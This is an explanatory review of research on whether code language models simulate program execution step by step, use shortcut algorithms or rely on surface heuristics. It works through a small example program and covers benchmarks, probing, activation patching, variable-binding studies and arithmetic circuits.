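# Do code language models simulate execution or predict outputs from surface heuristics?

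## What would it mean to simulate a program rather than guess its output?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is code, and models trained on enough of it can write programs, explain them and find bugs in them. They can also predict what a short program will return or print for a given input, without running it. This task is called output prediction, and the answers are easy to check by running the program.

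Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval* to test simulation, using 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each simple enough for a good programmer to work through in a minute or so without notes. GPT-4, the best of the twenty models they tested, gave the right output for 63% of the functions when it answered at once and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested current models on harder programs, mostly from contests. On the shorter runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.0% of the outputs right with high reasoning and 46.2% at the provider's minimal setting. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 91.5% with high reasoning and 19.2% with reasoning off.

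Chen and colleagues note that a model may simulate the program's updates, derive a formula that skips them, or recognise a familiar algorithm, and that one cannot tell which from accuracy alone. Individual mistakes are also hard to interpret. One function in the test by Gu and colleagues removes any trailing a's from a string and then any trailing e's. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in e and the first instruction therefore removes nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is what the two instructions would give in the opposite order. The model may have taken the right steps in the wrong order, or it may have loosely assumed that a program for stripping a's and e's leaves neither behind.

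### One program, worked by hand

A smaller example makes the alternatives easier to separate.

```
x = 3
for i in range(4):
    if x % 2 == 1:
        x = x + 5
    else:
        x = x // 2
print(x)
```

The variable x starts at 3. The program loops four times, adding 5 to x if x is odd and halving it otherwise. The program state is the values of all variables at a given moment, though only x matters here because i just counts the passes. An execution trace lists the steps of a run in order, with the program state after each. The first pass changes x to 8 because 3 is odd, and the next three halve it to 4, 2 and then 1, which the program prints.

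If only the 5 is changed, to a 3, the states become 6, 3, 6, 3, and the program prints 3. A small edit like this that changes the output is a mutation. Renaming x to "total" would be a meaning-preserving change, because the program would print the same thing whatever number it started from. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces. By that definition, the mutation changes the program's meaning but the renaming does not, if we ignore the variable names in the traces.

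### Three ways to reach the right answer

On the most literal account, a model reaches a correct answer by stepwise simulation, computing the program's successive states in order, each from the one before. A model that works this way gets 8 from 3, then 4 from 8, and so on. For the mutated program, it uses the same procedure with a different constant and gets 3. Its errors should also follow a recognisable pattern, with each mistake carried into later steps. If it wrongly halves 8 to 5, the remaining passes give 10 and then 5, so it answers 5. Longer runs give it more chances to make a mistake.

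A shortcut algorithm also respects what the program means, but needs fewer steps in sequence than the program takes. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out the theory for machines with a finite number of states, in which each state follows from the previous one and the next input symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the input symbol at that step, and δ is the rule that gives the next state. The worked program fits this description because x, starting from 3, only ever takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and the input is the same instruction at every step. One pass sends 1 to 6, 2 to 1, 3 to 8, 4 to 2, 6 to 3 and 8 to 4. Combining this rule with itself gives a two-pass rule, which sends 3 to 4 and 4 to 1. Combining the two-pass rule with itself gives a four-pass rule, which sends 3 to 1. This takes two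 rounds of combining instead of four updates, and a run of 1,024 passes would take ten rounds.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can do this for any such machine using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the run's length. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the run. They also found that small transformers learn shortcuts under ordinary training, but that these learned shortcuts do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences longer than those in training. So failure on a long run is weak evidence that a model was guessing on the short ones.

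Other shortcuts exploit a regularity in one particular program. In the worked example, x returns to 3 after six passes (3, 8, 4, 2, 1, 6, 3), so its value after a thousand passes is the same as after four, which is 1. Chen and colleagues print the main loop of a more realistic example, a contest program. It loops 1,002 times over a string made of "01" repeated 501 times and outputs 251,502. This equals 501 × 502, and algebra on the loop shows that n repeats always give n × (n + 1). A model that detected this pattern could replace a thousand updates with one multiplication.

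The remaining possibility is a surface heuristic, a rule that predicts the output from features that usually go with it and fails when those features appear with a different output. The worked program looks a lot like the Collatz procedure, which halves even numbers and triples odd ones and adds 1. Every starting number that anyone has tried ends up at 1, so it is reasonable to guess that a loop that halves even numbers will end at 1. That guess is correct for the worked program but wrong for the mutated one, where a model that relied on it would still answer 1. Giving the original program's output for a mutated one is called reversion.

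| Account | Original program | 5 changed to 3 | What one would expect inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise simulation | 1 | 3 | 8, 4, 2 and 1 arise in that order, and altering one alters those after it |
| Shortcut algorithm | 1 | 3 | Combined rules, a cycle or a formula; intermediate states may be absent, or may all appear at once |
| Surface heuristic | 1 | Often still 1 | Features of the text that tend to go with 1; the intermediate states play no part in the answer |

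One mutation is a weak test, because a poor rule such as "answer with the program's starting number" can happen to give the right output for the mutated program. A better test measures how the model's answers change across many edits, including some that don't change the output.

Discussions of this subject easily overlook the middle row of the table. A model can get the mutated program right for a good reason without stepping through the states, by combining rules or finding the cycle. Evidence that it does not step through them is therefore not evidence that it only matches patterns, though it is sometimes taken that way. Finding 8, 4, 2 and 1 inside a model does not establish stepwise simulation either, because a shortcut could also produce those values. Liu and colleagues use "simulation" for any network that gives the right list of states, by whatever route, and the networks they studied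 produce the whole list in parallel. Stepwise simulation also requires that the model compute each value from the one before.

A model can also combine methods. It might add 5 to 3 in the ordinary way, then use the fact that 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and three passes remain to get 1 without halving anything. The same model might fall back on the Collatz guess when the loop is longer or the numbers are awkward. It is therefore safer to ask what a given model does on a given kind of program than what models do in general.

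### An early attempt at the question

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) studied this question using a Google model with 137 billion parameters, trained on web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia but no dedicated collection of source files. They gave the model short Python functions known to be correct and asked what each would return on a test input, varying how much other information the prompt included.

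The model predicted the correct output 16.4% of the time when given only the code, 17.6% when given only a plain description of the task, and 27.2% when given only two example inputs with their outputs. Adding the code to the examples raised accuracy to 28.8%, and adding the description instead raised it to 28.6%. The code added very little, even though it is the only one of the three that fully determines the output. Austin and colleagues concluded that the models were in some sense not really reading the source. When a function counted as correct only if the model got two different inputs right, accuracy from the code alone fell to 8.6%. This also suggests that the model wasn't executing the code, since a model that could execute a function on one input should usually be able to do so on another.

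The result from the description is ambiguous. Someone who knows that a function sums a list can work out the output from that meaning alone, without seeing the particular code.

Of the model's individual attempts to write a program, 16.8% worked, close to the 16.4% of its output predictions that were correct. It produced a working solution for about 59% of the programming tasks, but it had 80 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed, while it had a single attempt at each prediction. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, since a program had to pass three tests and a prediction had to match one value, but most of the apparent gap between writing and executing programs comes from the 80 attempts.

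### What happens between the code and the answer

Telling the three accounts apart usually means looking inside the network, and for that a rough picture of a transformer is enough.

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation. At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. Each layer of the network in turn reads from this vector and adds something to it. A layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token position to another; one of them might bring the 3 from the program's first line to the place where the loop tests x. The MLP consists of units called neurons and transforms the vector at a single position; it could turn "x is 3" and "add 5 if odd" into "x is 8". All the numbers the network computes along the way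 are called activations. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. If that token is the program's output, the model has given a direct answer. It has written no intermediate steps, so any intermediate computation happened inside the layers. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of sequential updates.

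With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, a model can work through a chain of updates much longer than the network is deep. If it first writes "x is now 8", those words become part of the text it reads in its next forward pass, and the next update can start from the written 8. A model could therefore produce a flawless written trace but still rely on guesswork when it has to answer at once, or the reverse. The settings on commercial models only roughly separate answers given with written reasoning from answers given without it. The 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from minimal reasoning, which may not be the same as none.

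### Reading the activations, and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a model's activations. To look for the value of x after the second pass, researchers could generate thousands of variants of the worked program with different starting values and constants, execute them to get the true values of x at that point, and record the model's activations at one layer and one token position. They would then train the probe on some of the variants and test it on the rest. If it predicts 4 for the original program, 3 for the mutated one, and the correct value for most of the others, the activations contain information about that value.

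A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued much of what activations contain, and warns against concluding too much from the presence of information alone. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) names two alternatives that a researcher has to rule out: the model may carry the information but not use it, or the activations may lack the information and the probe may have inferred it from other cues. Jin and Rinard apply the second alternative to programs. If the activations record only the input and the code, a capable enough probe could run the program itself. Using simple probes reduces this risk, as does Jin and Rinard's method of checking whether a new probe can learn a made-up meaning for the same instructions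 equally well.

The worked program shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose every test program keeps the rule "add 5" and starts from one of the six values in the cycle. Then x is 4 after two passes exactly when it was 3 at the start, and exactly when it is 1 at the end. A probe could therefore recover the value after two passes from the first line of the program, or from a final answer that the model reached without simulating the run. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) points out that, in general, a probe detects something correlated with the property of interest but does not identify what that is. Varying the rule as well as the starting value helps because it breaks the correlation.

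To learn whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to interfere with that information. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which has three runs. Here the model would read the original program while the researcher stores its activations, then read the mutated program, and then read the mutated program again with one activation replaced by its stored counterpart. The effect is typically measured as a difference of scores, here the score for "1" minus the score for "3", on a scale where 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. Repeating this for every layer, position and head shows where the difference between the two programs affects the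 answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from the original run into the mutated one tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the original answer. Copying the other way tests whether the original activation is necessary for keeping that answer. The two tests can give different results. If two programs differ in both the starting value and the constant, and an MLP needs both to compute the next state, copying only one original value into the mutated run doesn't restore the answer, but copying either mutated value into the original run breaks it. If two heads each carry the value of x, copying one head's original activation into the mutated run is enough to restore the answer, and copying one head's mutated activation into the original run doesn't change it.

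Ablation is less specific than patching. It replaces an activation with zeros, or with its average over many texts, to test whether the output gets worse. If ablating a head ruins the answer to the worked program, the head may have carried the value of x. It may equally have carried the fact that the text is Python or that the answer should be a number, because ablation removes all of the head's information at once. Patching holds constant whatever the two programs share, so it cannot detect components that do the same thing in both runs. When the programs differ only in using 5 or 3, for example, patching will not reveal a head that recognises loops.

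An unchanged output does not prove that the relevant information lay elsewhere, although that is how *PatchLens* (2026), an explanation of patching for non-experts, explains it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over much of its work. In one study, they made up for about 70% of the loss. Results also depend on how the input is changed. Zhang and Nanda located factual recall in a small model and found a peak two to five times higher when they added random noise to the input than when they swapped one name for another. They recommend the swap because it gives the model a normal kind of input. Changing a 5 to a 3 in a program is also a swap, so short programs are rather well suited to patching.

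Even a clean positive result is hard to interpret if the comparison program is poorly chosen. Suppose the researcher compares the original program with one that starts at 6, whose states are 3, 8, 4, 2. Copying that run's state after the second pass into the original replaces 4 with 8, and two more passes lead to 2. But the other program also outputs 2, so the result would look the same if the activation had carried a finished answer. The mutated program is a more informative comparison. Its state after two passes is 3. If that 3 is copied into the original run, where the rule is still "add 5", the last two passes give 8 and then 4. Neither program outputs 4 on its own, so that answer is hard to explain unless the model uses the copied value as the current state of x and continues from there. An answer of 3 would be ambiguous, because the patch might have carried over the mutated rule or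 the finished output.

An answer of 4 would show that, on these prompts, the model uses the value after two passes. It would not show how the model gets from that value to the answer, because a rule combining the last two passes would also turn 3 into 4. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about the insides of models, that several explanations can fit the same evidence equally well and only a further kind of intervention can distinguish among them. Here, that would mean finding the 8 that should exist after the third pass in the patched run and replacing it with a 6. If the answer then changes from 4 to 3, the model is using that third state as well.

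## Do models keep track of variables and intermediate values?

A model that simulates a program step by step has to hold the variables' current values in its activations and use them to compute the next ones. The clearest evidence of something like this comes from small transformers that researchers trained on very simple languages. Patching experiments show that large pretrained models can look up a variable's value when the text states it. The evidence that they also hold the intermediate values a program computes is much weaker.

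### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. They used an 8-by-8 grid and five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. The programs had no loops or branches, so each instruction produced exactly one new program state.

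Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, the five grids that a program turns them into, and then the program, which was six to ten instructions long. The examples never included the intermediate grids. The model had to write a program that fit the grids rather than predict a program's output. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new sets of grids were correct.

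Jin and Rinard tested whether the model represented the grids that were not in its input. They recorded its activations as it generated each instruction, averaged them over the layers, and executed the unfinished program to get the robot's true state at that point. They trained probes on these averages to predict the direction the robot faced, its position relative to where it started, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. At the end of training, the geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a one-layer MLP and 82.3% for a two-layer MLP.

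The probes' scores rose late in training. For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, about 10% of them correct. At one point it wrote nine "pick up a marker" instructions whatever grids it was given, which makes a probe's task trivial because the robot never moves. The programs then became more varied but not much better, and the probes' scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%, and so did the scores rise. Over the second half of training, the two were closely correlated, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.90 depending on the probe. This is consistent with the model learning to represent the robot's state because this helped it write programs, although any two quantities that rise together over one training run will correlate.

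Jin and Rinard raise the objection that their probes, rather than the model, might have computed the robot's position from a record of the grids and instructions. To test this, they changed what the instructions mean, executed the model's programs under the new rules, and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations. In one altered language, "turn left" and "turn right" trade meanings. In another, which they call adversarial, "turn right" moves the robot forward, "move" turns it left, and the other three instructions also get new meanings. A probe that only interprets a list of instructions should learn any of these languages about equally well.

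| Probe | Real language | Left and right swapped | Adversarial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores fell in every case, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations represent the real states, not just the text. The linear probe on swapped turns probably gives the most convincing comparison, because the two languages are equally hard, a linear probe can't compute much by itself, and its score still fell by 5.9 points. The two-layer probe's score fell by only 1.7 points. This smaller drop is hard to interpret because the altered path mirrors the real one unless an obstacle intervenes, and a stronger probe could learn to undo the reflection.

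The adversarial language produces larger drops, but it may simply be harder to interpret, since four of its five instructions turn the robot, compared with two in the real language. The prompt also shows where the robot should end up, and a correct program takes it there, so activations that merely recorded this position would help a probe for the real language more than a probe for the adversarial one. The two-layer probe still scored 76.1% on a language the model had never learned, so the probe itself, rather than the model, could account for a good part of its 82.3% on the real language.

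Jin and Rinard call their test an intervention, but it changes only the probe's training labels and leaves the model's computation alone. It shows that a probe can decode information about the robot's state, but not that the model used this information to choose its next instruction.

### Following a value from line to line

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on the model's computation, using an even simpler language. Variable binding is the association between a variable and its value. Their programs have sixteen assignments, each of which gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and a seventeenth line that asks for one variable's value. Here is a shortened program built around one of their examples:

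```
k = 3
m = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer requires going from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. Wu and colleagues count this as three hops, one for each assignment. The lines about k and m are distractors. The programs contain chains of one to four hops in equal proportions, and distractor chains can branch off from the one that matters. Wu and colleagues made the distractor chains long because, in early trials with easier programs, models used shortcuts, such as picking the value of the longest chain, instead of following the assignments.

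The model is a transformer with twelve layers, eight attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters, trained only on 450,000 such programs. It gives a direct answer after the final colon.

The model went through three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it was right about 12% of the time, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model began to answer with the digit on the first line, or sometimes the digit on the second line if it had one. This rule helps because the first line always contains a digit, since there is no earlier variable to copy, and long chains tend to start near the top. The model now got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. In the program above, the rule gives 3, which is wrong. The rule is a clear surface heuristic because it ignores which variable the last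 line asks about.

Accuracy rose from 56% to 99% in the third phase and ended above 99.9% on programs the model had not seen. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. The model did about as well when Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data, so it had not just memorised pairs like b = 8.

To trace how the finished model follows a chain, they changed the digit at its root, for example from 8 to 5. They then patched activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original, one layer and one token position at a time.

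For b = 8, q = b, z = q, this changes the answer to the new digit first at the 8, then at the b on the right of "q = b", the q on the right of "z = q", the z in the last line, and finally the colon. The value moves along the assignments in layers 6 to 9 and reaches the queried variable by layer 10.

Wu and colleagues also patched individual attention heads, using only programs whose answer comes after the second line. The fifth head in layer 6 matters most for the first hop, and a head in layer 7 also contributes. Three heads, one each in layers 7, 8 and 9, matter most for the second and third hops. The layer 8 head contributes to both, which suggests that the model represents a value in much the same way wherever it is in the chain. Three heads in layer 11 then move the value to the position where the model answers.

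They then looked for the part of the residual stream that holds the digit. Of the 256 directions they kept after simplifying the activations, ten were enough to predict the digit on a line and 26 to predict the variable's name. Swapping only the ten digit directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name directions did in 87.08%. These swaps show that the model reads the value from those directions, because changing them changes its answer.

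Patching traces values less completely through longer chains. In four-hop programs, it has no effect at positions beyond the second assignment in the chain. The model may pass the value along another path there, or several positions may carry it at once.

The model also did well on chains of up to thirteen hops, far longer than any in training, as long as the answer was not on the first two lines. Passing the value along one assignment per layer would take at least thirteen layers, and this model has twelve, so it may combine several hops at once, as a shortcut algorithm would. The task may also have been easier than the number of hops suggests. If these programs had the usual sixteen assignments, a thirteen-hop chain left room for only three others, so the model had very few digits to choose from.

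Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the complete program state from the model's activations at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes got the whole state right 8.90% of the time and the value of an assigned variable 30.87% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, which could explain the low accuracy.

That can't be quite right, because the question comes last. In this kind of transformer, activations on one line cannot depend on later lines, so the activations at "m = k" cannot reflect that the question will be about z. It seems more likely that the model computes a value for every line, including distractors, and stores each result at that line, where it can be used in processing later lines. A probe that tries to decode all the values from one vector would then recover little, even though the network as a whole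 holds most of them.

Whether this counts as stepwise simulation depends on how strictly the term is defined. The network does get the value at each assignment from the one before, at least in chains of up to three hops. But each assignment only copies the value, so z ends up with the same 8 that the program gave to b. Programs that change the value at each step, or tasks such as tracking permutations, require a network to do more than copy a digit.

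### The first-line rule survived

Wu and colleagues found that the model kept the crude rule from the second phase even after learning to follow chains, and built the general mechanism on top of it.

Patching shows that when the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more hops, the digit reaches the final colon after the first layer, without passing through the assignments in between. Replacing the activation there changes the answer in over 80% of cases, and this remains true until the end of training. For one-hop programs with the answer on line 1, the model seems to use a mixture of this direct route and the route through the assignments. The second-line rule, in contrast, faded as the general mechanism developed.

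The rule also shows up in the model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested the finished model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was on line 2 or later, accuracy stayed high at all lengths. When it was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A model that followed the chain would have no trouble with a five-line program whose answer is on line 1. The failures suggest that when the answer is on line 1, the model still relies on the old rule, which it learned for one program length, and doesn't switch to the general mechanism when the rule fails. Perhaps it never learned to switch because the rule already gave the right answers for such programs during training.

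This model follows assignments in most programs, but in the rest it gets the right answer by a method that hardly uses the program. The difference doesn't show in the 99.9% figure or in any of the model's answers to programs of the usual length.

### Names and values in pretrained models

Wu and colleagues' model was trained only on short lists of assignments. Pretrained models learn from ordinary text and code, and most causal studies of how they match names with values use English sentences. The problem is similar, because a model given the sentence "the apple is in box F and the computer is in box Q" has to keep the two pairs separate, just as it does with b = 8 and k = 3.

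Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They propose that the model labels each pair with a vector, which they call a binding ID. It adds one vector to the activations for both "Alice" and "France", and a different vector to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". The model would then answer a question about Bob by retrieving the country with Bob's label.

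Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the first pair's label and the second's, and used it to swap the labels. When they swapped only the countries' labels, accuracy fell from 99% to 0% for questions about the first person and from 100% to 3% for questions about the second. Swapping only the names' labels had almost the same effect. When they swapped both, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, as it should if all that matters is whether the labels match. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect. This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism, which they found in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families. However, they also describe a question-answering task that the model solves in another way, and their main experiments involve only two pairs at a time.

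Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. The model reads a description of what is in seven boxes and must then say what one of them contains. The researchers kept 72 heads and the MLPs intact and replaced the output of every other head with its average, and the model still reached its full accuracy of 66%. Guessing among the boxes would give 14%, and keeping a random set of 72 heads instead gave about zero.

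These heads carry the position of the right clause in the text, not the box's label or contents. Some heads gather information where the box first appears, and others pass it on to the end of the question. A last group uses it to attend to the object. Two versions of the model with further training on arithmetic answered 82% of the questions correctly, and the same 72 heads alone reached 72% to 73% in them. So training on arithmetic seems to have strengthened and extended a mechanism the model already had.

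Feng and Steinhardt report that moving the activations to other positions hardly affects the answer. This is compatible with a mechanism that depends on position if the label records the order in which the pairs appeared. Once the model has stored that order in the activations, their location no longer matters.

Looking up an item by its position is unreliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to twenty pairs or triples, using a patching experiment in which different ways of looking up an item lead to different answers. For example, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. The researchers then copy in an activation from another text, in which Ann comes second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann.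 The model should now answer "jam" if the copied activation encodes "the second pair", "ale" if it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

The models used all three: position, the name and the direct pointer. Position determined the answer almost entirely at the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many of the other answers there came from pairs close to the right position. The name and the direct pointer partly compensated for this imprecision. For one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, a formula combining all three predicted the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, which was worse than assuming that all the items were equally likely.

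If pretrained models read assignments in the same way, they should be most likely to confuse a variable with its neighbours when it is in the middle of a long program. They would then match a name with the wrong value, which could make an otherwise correct simulation fail.

### When the value changes

In the experiments on cities, boxes and drinks, the facts stay the same once the text has stated them. Prakash and colleagues adapted their task from one in which the contents of the boxes change, and removed the changes. Variables in a program matter mostly because they change. In the worked program from the previous section, x goes from 3 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a model that only retrieves the value the text gave x will still get 3.

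Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used probes to look for such computed values, but mostly failed to establish that they were there. They ran solutions to two standard sets of Python exercises to get the final value of a variable, then trained probes on four code models to predict that value. For three of the four models, the probes did about three times better than picking at random from the possible values.

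But this baseline is too low, because the right value often appears somewhere in the prompt, and guessing among the candidates there would be right about 31% of the time. The probes scored between 0.9 and 1.2 times as well as such guessing, and none of the differences was statistically clear. On the version of the box task in which the contents change, the probes recovered a box's original contents 54% to 87% of the time and its current contents 0% to 29% of the time. On functions from CRUXEval, the test by Gu and colleagues, probes at the answer's position found the function's input far more easily than its output.

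These failures are weaker evidence against simulation than they may seem. Ravulapalli and Chadha mainly looked for cases where a probe can find the right value even though the model answers wrongly, but a model that answers wrongly may never have computed the right value. On CRUXEval they had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, though they had planned for at least 40. They also acknowledge that gaps in their released code and data limit how far others can reproduce the study.

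One of Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests had a positive result. Six models tracked a variable through Python programs whose text, according to Ravulapalli and Chadha, doesn't state the value the model has to give. On the questions the models got wrong, a probe found the right value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the candidates would. But the right value was the model's own second choice in 29% to 41% of these cases, and the probe didn't do better than the model's output scores for any of the six models. The result therefore doesn't show that the models held information that was missing from their output.

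They also tried to establish causation on the executed Python programs by pushing the activations towards the value that the probe had read. In the model with the clearest results, this corrected 49% of the wrong answers, but pushing towards a wrong value corrected 33%. Wrong values corrected some answers in every model they tested, so the corrections can't show that the models were using the right values.

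There is good causal evidence of binding in pretrained models, but only for values that the text states and never changes. For values that change, Ravulapalli and Chadha offer mixed decoding results and no convincing causal evidence.

### What a variable is for

A model might also represent how a variable behaves without representing its current value. In the worked program, it could represent that i counts upwards but not that i is now 2. Researchers who study how people understand programs call this behaviour the variable's role, and a list by Jorma Sajaniemi has eleven roles. A stepper, such as i, goes through predictable values. A gatherer, such as a running total, accumulates values. A most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far, such as the smallest number in a list.

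Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, wrote rules that detect all eleven roles automatically and applied them to 126,926 real source files. They then trained probes on five pretrained models with 2 to 12 billion parameters to distinguish variables that have a given role from similar ones that don't. Average precision was 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a probe with no information. For every role and model, the probes outperformed classifiers that saw only the variable's name or the text of the preceding code. Giving the variables neutral names made little difference, so the probes did not rely only on names like "total" or "max".

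A harder test used edits that removed a variable's role, for example by making a variable that kept the smallest number do something else. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the code text. But when the probes had to classify edited variables as having the role or not, they wrongly classified 68% to 71% of them as still having it. The probes evidently respond in part to the code that usually surrounds a variable with that role, which the edits leave in place.

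Vasson and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information when they write code. In three Gemma models, they removed directions associated with a role. They took these directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Removing the directions made the role disappear from the model's program in 41 of 91 cases for the smallest model and 131 of 187 for the largest. Only 2 of those 41 programs and 15 of those 131 still passed their tests.

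Removing the role directions produced working programs with a changed role 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random directions did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the directions gave no clearer advantage. These experiments show that one can decode roles, but they produced too few working programs to rule out that the models use them.

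## How do models do the arithmetic inside a program?

To simulate the worked program, a model has to keep track of x and also calculate that 3 + 5 is 8 and that 8 // 2 is 4. Most research on how models calculate looks at direct answers to bare sums such as "226 − 68 =". Researchers can generate thousands of these, and the models they study process each number up to several hundred as a single token. In these experiments, models seem to combine many partial clues about the answer instead of working digit by digit as people do on paper. The neurons that do this for bare sums also seem to do it for sums in Python, although the numbers probably reach them by a different route.

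### Many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four pretrained models that do arithmetic. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They gave it a problem it could solve, such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They counted the component as important if this made the correct answer, 158, less likely or the unrelated problem's answer, 38, more likely.

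The components that mattered form a small circuit, meaning a part of the network that performs one task. Three attention heads serve all four operations, one copying the first number to the final position (the equals sign), one the second number, and one the operator. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. A linear probe could read the answer only there and from layer 16 onwards. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the right answer's score came to the highest score.

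Within those MLPs, each operation needs only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them. To find out what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activity for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Others respond to a remainder, for example when the first number is even, or to a digit pattern, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. A few respond when the two numbers are equal. An automatic check matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule, but it accepted a match when as few as 60% of the problems that fit the rule were among those that activated the neuron most.

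An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector can raise the scores of particular output tokens. The neuron in layer 24 raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers mostly seem to provide information for later layers.

Neurons can together produce 158 as the answer to 226 − 68 even if no single neuron identifies it. Suppose that the range neuron adds one point to each number from 150 to 180, a second neuron adds a point to numbers that end in 8, and a third adds a point to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The last two neurons are invented for this example, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of both kinds. 158 gets three points, and every other number gets at most two. For example, 168 is in the range and ends in 8, but it is divisible by 3. In the real model, many more neurons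 add unequal amounts, and the model is right if the correct answer ends up with the highest total.

Without the range neuron, 158 would tie with 128, 188 and every other number that ends in 8 and has the right remainder. If other neurons also favoured numbers near 158, the model would still answer correctly. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar when they switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and accuracy on other sums fell less.

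For each sum, they then switched off neurons whose rules applied to its numbers and answer. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the other models, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

This experiment shows that the labelled neurons produce the answer, but it doesn't rule out a more orderly computation that determines when they are active. For rules about the result, the matching procedure takes into account which answers a neuron promotes, so switching off neurons that promote 158 should make 158 less likely, whatever activated them.

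The model seems to get sums wrong because its rules support the correct answer too weakly, not because too few rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", a term easily confused with surface heuristics. Unlike the Collatz guess about the worked program, these heuristics depend on the numbers in the sum, and most of those that apply correctly describe the answer. If 68 is changed to 69, the neurons for last digits and remainders should promote different answers. A model that uses these heuristics calculates inexactly, but it still responds to what the sum means.

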